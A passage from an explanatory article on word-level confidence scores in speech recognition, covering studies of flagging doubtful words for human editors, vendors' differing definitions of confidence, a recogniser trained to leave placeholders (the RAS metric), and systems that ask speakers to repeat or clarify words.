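| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 0.70 | 48% | 54% |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 0.81 | 55% | 59% |
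| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 54% | 41% |
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 52% | 60% |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 41% | 50% |

About half of the flagged words had been transcribed correctly, and about half of the errors went unflagged. These are best-case figures, because Kuhn and colleagues used the reference transcripts to choose the thresholds. The best threshold also varied between recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for Whisper. An average confidence of 0.94 corresponded to a WER of 8% for Whisper, 12% for Deepgram and 24% for Google, so scores from different products can't be compared directly.

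Within each product, transcripts with lower average confidence tended to have higher WERs, with rank correlations between −0.42 and −0.88. The confidence scores may therefore be more useful for choosing which recordings to review than for finding individual errors.

In the second part of the study, 36 native German speakers corrected Whisper's transcripts of German recordings. The transcripts had WERs of about 6%. Participants edited while the audio played and could not replay it. Each person worked once without marks, once with a wavy red line under about 4% of the words, and once with 13% to 21% underlined. They removed 47% of the errors without marks, 48% with fewer words underlined and 45% with more. The differences were not statistically significant.

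With the lighter marking, the odds that a participant changed an underlined word were 2.6 times as high as for other words, although the total number of corrections stayed about the same. With the heavier marking, the effect was not statistically significant. More than half of the words underlined in the heavier marking must have been correct, because only about 6% of all words were wrong. Participants were about evenly split between preferring the lighter marking and preferring none, and ten of the sixteen who left comments called the marks irritating.

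A study of 36 people could miss a small benefit, and editors who can replay the audio may use marks better. But the result also affects the cost rule, which assumes that reviewers catch every error. If a reviewer catches only half of the errors, the cost of reviewing a word rises from 1 to 1 + 5(1 − p), and review is worthwhile only when p is below 0.8. Kuhn and colleagues did not test poor transcripts. If half the words were wrong, accurate marks would cover half the page, and making a new transcript might be quicker than correcting the old one.

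Deaf and hard-of-hearing people who read live captions cannot check them against the audio, so marking a doubtful word shows them that it may be wrong but not what it should be. Students in the design sessions for *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) preferred to have such words marked with a red squiggly line because they knew it from word processors. In earlier studies that Kuhn and colleagues review, some caption readers who liked the idea of marked words preferred unmarked captions after trying both.

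### What products return as "confidence"

Most commercial recognisers return a number between 0 and 1 for each word, but the companies explain it differently. Deepgram's *Understanding word confidence scores* makes the strongest claim, that the score is a calibrated probability, so about 93% of the words scored at 0.93 should be right. AWS's *Item* defines a higher score as a higher probability that the word matches the speech. But the company's *Amazon Transcribe supports word-level confidence scores for streaming transcription* (2021) calls the scores "self-evaluations" and warns customers not to confuse them with measurements of accuracy. Medallia's *Confidence scores* has a similar warning.

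Google explains confidence values differently for different products. Google Cloud's *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels* describes the value as a degree of accuracy. For Chirp 3, a newer recogniser, Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* lists word confidence as unsupported and adds that the software returns a value, "but it isn't truly a confidence score". In Google Cloud's reference for its video service, 0.0 means that no score was set, so a program that discards low-scoring words would delete words with no score even if they were right.

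Some products return no confidence scores. OpenAI's *Transcriptions* limits token log-probabilities to gpt-4o-transcribe and its smaller version. The newer gpt-transcribe returns a list of detected languages, which is empty if the model could not reliably identify any. An empty list may indicate unusable audio, but it doesn't score individual words. For hosted Whisper, OpenAI advises treating a segment as silent if its no-speech probability is above 1.0 and its average log-probability is below −1. No probability can exceed 1, so the rule never applies as written. The downloadable version of Whisper uses a no-speech threshold of 0.6.

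Companies also calculate confidence scores for whole transcripts differently. AssemblyAI averages the word scores, which it derives from softmax and language model probabilities (*How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?*). Deepgram uses the median for streaming with its Nova-3 model. If 55 of 100 words score 0.98 and the other 45 score 0.20, the average is 0.63 but the median is 0.98. A transcript scored by its median can therefore pass a strict threshold even when nearly half its words have low scores.

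Deepgram suggests flagging either words with confidence below about 0.65 or a number of words that depends on the audio. The second method multiplies the number of words by one minus their average confidence and flags that many of the lowest-scoring words. For 1,000 words with an average of 0.95, it flags 50, so if 500 words are wrong, it misses at least 450 errors. Deepgram warns that its model can be "confidently wrong" on accents that are rare in the training data or when the customer chooses the wrong language, so its claim of calibration does not cover large mismatches between training and test conditions.

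Soniox's *Confidence scores in speech recognition* advises customers to find a threshold by transcribing some of their own audio, and to compare scores only within one transcript. The correlations Kuhn and colleagues found suggest that this last restriction is too strict when the recordings are fairly similar, but it is sensible under mismatch. Users of open recognisers such as Whisper and Parakeet can also compute entropy or train a confidence module on the network's internal values.

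### Rejecting audio before transcription

Software can also reject a recording before the recogniser produces any text. Chirp 3 has an optional filter that discards speech that is too quiet relative to the background. Customers set its strength from 0, which keeps everything, to 1,000, which removes everything. Such a filter may prevent some invented text, but it also removes faint speech, leaving no words in the transcript that could be given a confidence score.

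*SURE-Voice* (2026) tests a filter of this kind for language models that accept audio. Its developers first tried simply instructing the models to answer "ABSTAIN" when a recording had no clear speech or no single main speaker. Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni abstained too often on usable speech, and Qwen-Audio-Chat mostly ignored the instruction. A separate filter, which includes a confidence check, raised the share of unusable recordings that Qwen2-Audio handled correctly from 1.4% to 91.4%. The share for usable speech was 83.3%. Most of the remaining errors involved sounds close to speech, such as crying, laughter and breathing.

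### A recogniser that leaves gaps

Rejecting a whole recording also discards the words that the recogniser got right. Huang, Qiu and colleagues therefore trained a recogniser to output a placeholder wherever it could not make out the words, and to transcribe the rest. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, also introduced a metric for such transcripts, the reliability-aware score:

RAS = (C − g) / N

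C is the number of correct words and N is the number of words spoken. The cost g is an edit distance in which each substituted, deleted or inserted word costs 1, as in the WER. A placeholder can stand for any number of neighbouring words and costs α for each of them, or α in total if nobody spoke there. With α = 0.5064, the value that Huang and colleagues use, the score for "turn the heating down" would be:

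| Output | Correct words | Cost | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn the heating down | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| turn the heating [gap] | 3 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| turn the heating town | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| turn the [gap] | 2 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| turn the heat in town | 2 | 3 | −0.25 |
| [gap] | 0 | 2.03 | −0.51 |

To choose α, Huang and colleagues showed people two transcripts of the same medical or meeting recording, alongside the correct text, and asked which was more reliable. One was an ordinary transcript with errors. The other had placeholders in place of the errors and a few correct words. The researchers modelled the probability of preferring the second transcript as σ(RAS₂ − RAS₁), where σ is the logistic function, and looked for the α that best explained the answers. The 980 judgements from 42 people gave an α of 0.5064.

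This weight makes guessing attractive. If the recogniser's best guess for a spoken word has probability p of being right, guessing adds 2p − 1 to C − g on average, while a placeholder subtracts α. Guessing is better whenever

p > (1 − α)/2

With α = 0.5064, the threshold is about 0.25, so a recogniser that maximises RAS outputs words even when they are probably wrong. Huang and colleagues recommend fitting α to each application. But α must lie between 0 and 1, so the threshold cannot exceed 0.5, and the metric cannot represent cases like the one above, where an error counts ten times as much as a review and the threshold should be 0.9.

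Training had two stages and started from Whisper-Tiny, the smallest Whisper model:

1. The model transcribed the training recordings, and software compared its output with the reference transcripts. It kept the correct words and put placeholders where words were wrong or missing. The model then trained on these edited transcripts.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model produced eight transcripts for each recording. The software scored each with RAS and adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely.

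Because the first stage also marks missing words, the model can learn to show where it has skipped something. For comparison, the researchers took the original model and replaced every word whose softmax score fell below a threshold. They tuned this threshold separately on each collection to give the highest RAS. The tests used audiobooks and TALCS, a collection of speech that mixes Mandarin and English:

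| System | RAS, audiobooks | RAS, mixed speech | Correct words, mixed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.860 | −0.109 | 58.7% |
| Original model with softmax threshold | 0.865 | −0.065 | 56.0% |
| After stage 1 | 0.870 | 0.405 | 65.2% |
| After both stages | 0.881 | 0.479 | 73.9% |
| Original model, errors replaced using the reference | 0.903 | 0.377 | 58.7% |

Without placeholders, the cost divided by N is the WER, which was about 70% for the original model on mixed speech. Confidence measures should catch this kind of failure, but thresholding the softmax scores barely helped.

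The trained model's RAS of 0.479 is higher than the 0.377 that comes from replacing every error of the original model with a placeholder, so abstention alone cannot explain it. Training also improved recognition, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and the share of correct words rose from 58.7% to 73.9%. An ordinary recogniser that got 73.9% of the words right, inserted none and never abstained would have almost the same RAS, 0.739 − 0.261 = 0.478. The trained model probably inserts some words, which lower its RAS, so its placeholders may still help offset that loss. The experiment lacks the comparison that would settle this, with a Whisper-Tiny trained on the same mixed speech in the ordinary way and a threshold on its softmax scores.

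*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that answer questions. The apparent benefit of training them to abstain came largely from better answers, and the models improved little at deciding when to abstain.

In white noise at 0 dB, the two-stage training raised RAS on audiobooks by 0.27, compared with 0.02 on clean recordings. The training recordings included the same noise at the same levels, and the mixed speech also came from a collection with its own training set. So it is unknown whether the model would leave gaps or go back to guessing on a kind of audio it had never trained on. Larger Whisper models may benefit less because they make fewer errors to begin with.

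### Asking the speaker

In a live conversation, software can get the missing words from the speaker. Peng and colleagues built a system that chooses its question according to the cause of the error. If noise probably hid a word, the system asks the user to repeat it or move somewhere quieter. If the audio was clear but the word was unfamiliar, it asks for an explanation or a spelling. Small networks trained on the recogniser's internal values make this diagnosis, and another detects missing words. A language model then asks questions for up to three rounds. The WERs were:

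| Speech | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.6% | 12.1% |
| Gigaspeech, a large mixed collection | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| Indian-accented English | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Newspaper sentences | 4.2% | 3.8% |

In these conversations, a language model played the user and a synthetic voice spoke its replies. In the main experiment, this voice was clean and had no accent. When the replies imitated the original Indian-accented speakers, the WER after three rounds was 5.2% instead of 4.7%, which removed about a third of the improvement. On newspaper sentences, a language model that corrected the transcript from the recogniser's four best hypotheses did as well without asking the user anything.

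The diagnosis of acoustic problems was often wrong, with an F1 of only 6.8% for reverberation and 15.8% for noise. Utterances with a wrong diagnosis still kept about 60% of the improvement, probably because most kinds of question make the user repeat the words. The error detectors were also not always better than entropy on new kinds of speech. On one set of spoken instructions, they found 43.6% of the wrong words, while entropy found 75.0% with about the same share of false alarms.

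Parashar and colleagues' software decides when to ask a speaker to repeat words. For each word, a trained scorer estimates how many errors a repetition would fix, including words missing just before it. The software asks when the total exceeds a fixed penalty for interrupting plus a smaller penalty for each word the speaker must repeat. For example, if the penalties are 2 and 0.2, it would not ask about a single doubtful word with 0.9 expected errors, because the penalty would be 2.2. It would ask about three neighbouring words with 0.9, 1.4 and 0.8 expected errors, because their total of 3.1 exceeds the penalty of 2.6. The software quotes the words on either side of the doubtful stretch and asks what came between them.

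With the threshold set so that 70% of flagged tokens were wrong, the scorer found between 10.0% and 49.4% of the errors, depending on the collection. The lowest figure was for a set of dinner parties with only 0.7 hours of training speech. A scorer trained on 28.5 hours of other dinner parties found 24.4% of the errors in that set, so training on a larger collection of similar speech can work better than training on a small sample of the target speech.

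Parashar and colleagues tested a system that interrupts speakers with questions, using meetings with a WER of about 30% and dinner parties with a WER of about 64%. In meetings, roughly five interruptions a minute removed 23% of the errors if a synthetic voice gave the replies, and 16% if the replies came from the speakers' headset recordings. At dinner parties, about six interruptions a minute removed 18% and 13% respectively. The WER there would still be above 50%, and few people would put up with so many questions for such a transcript. The researchers also warn that speakers whose accents are rare in the training data might be interrupted more often, but they did not measure this.
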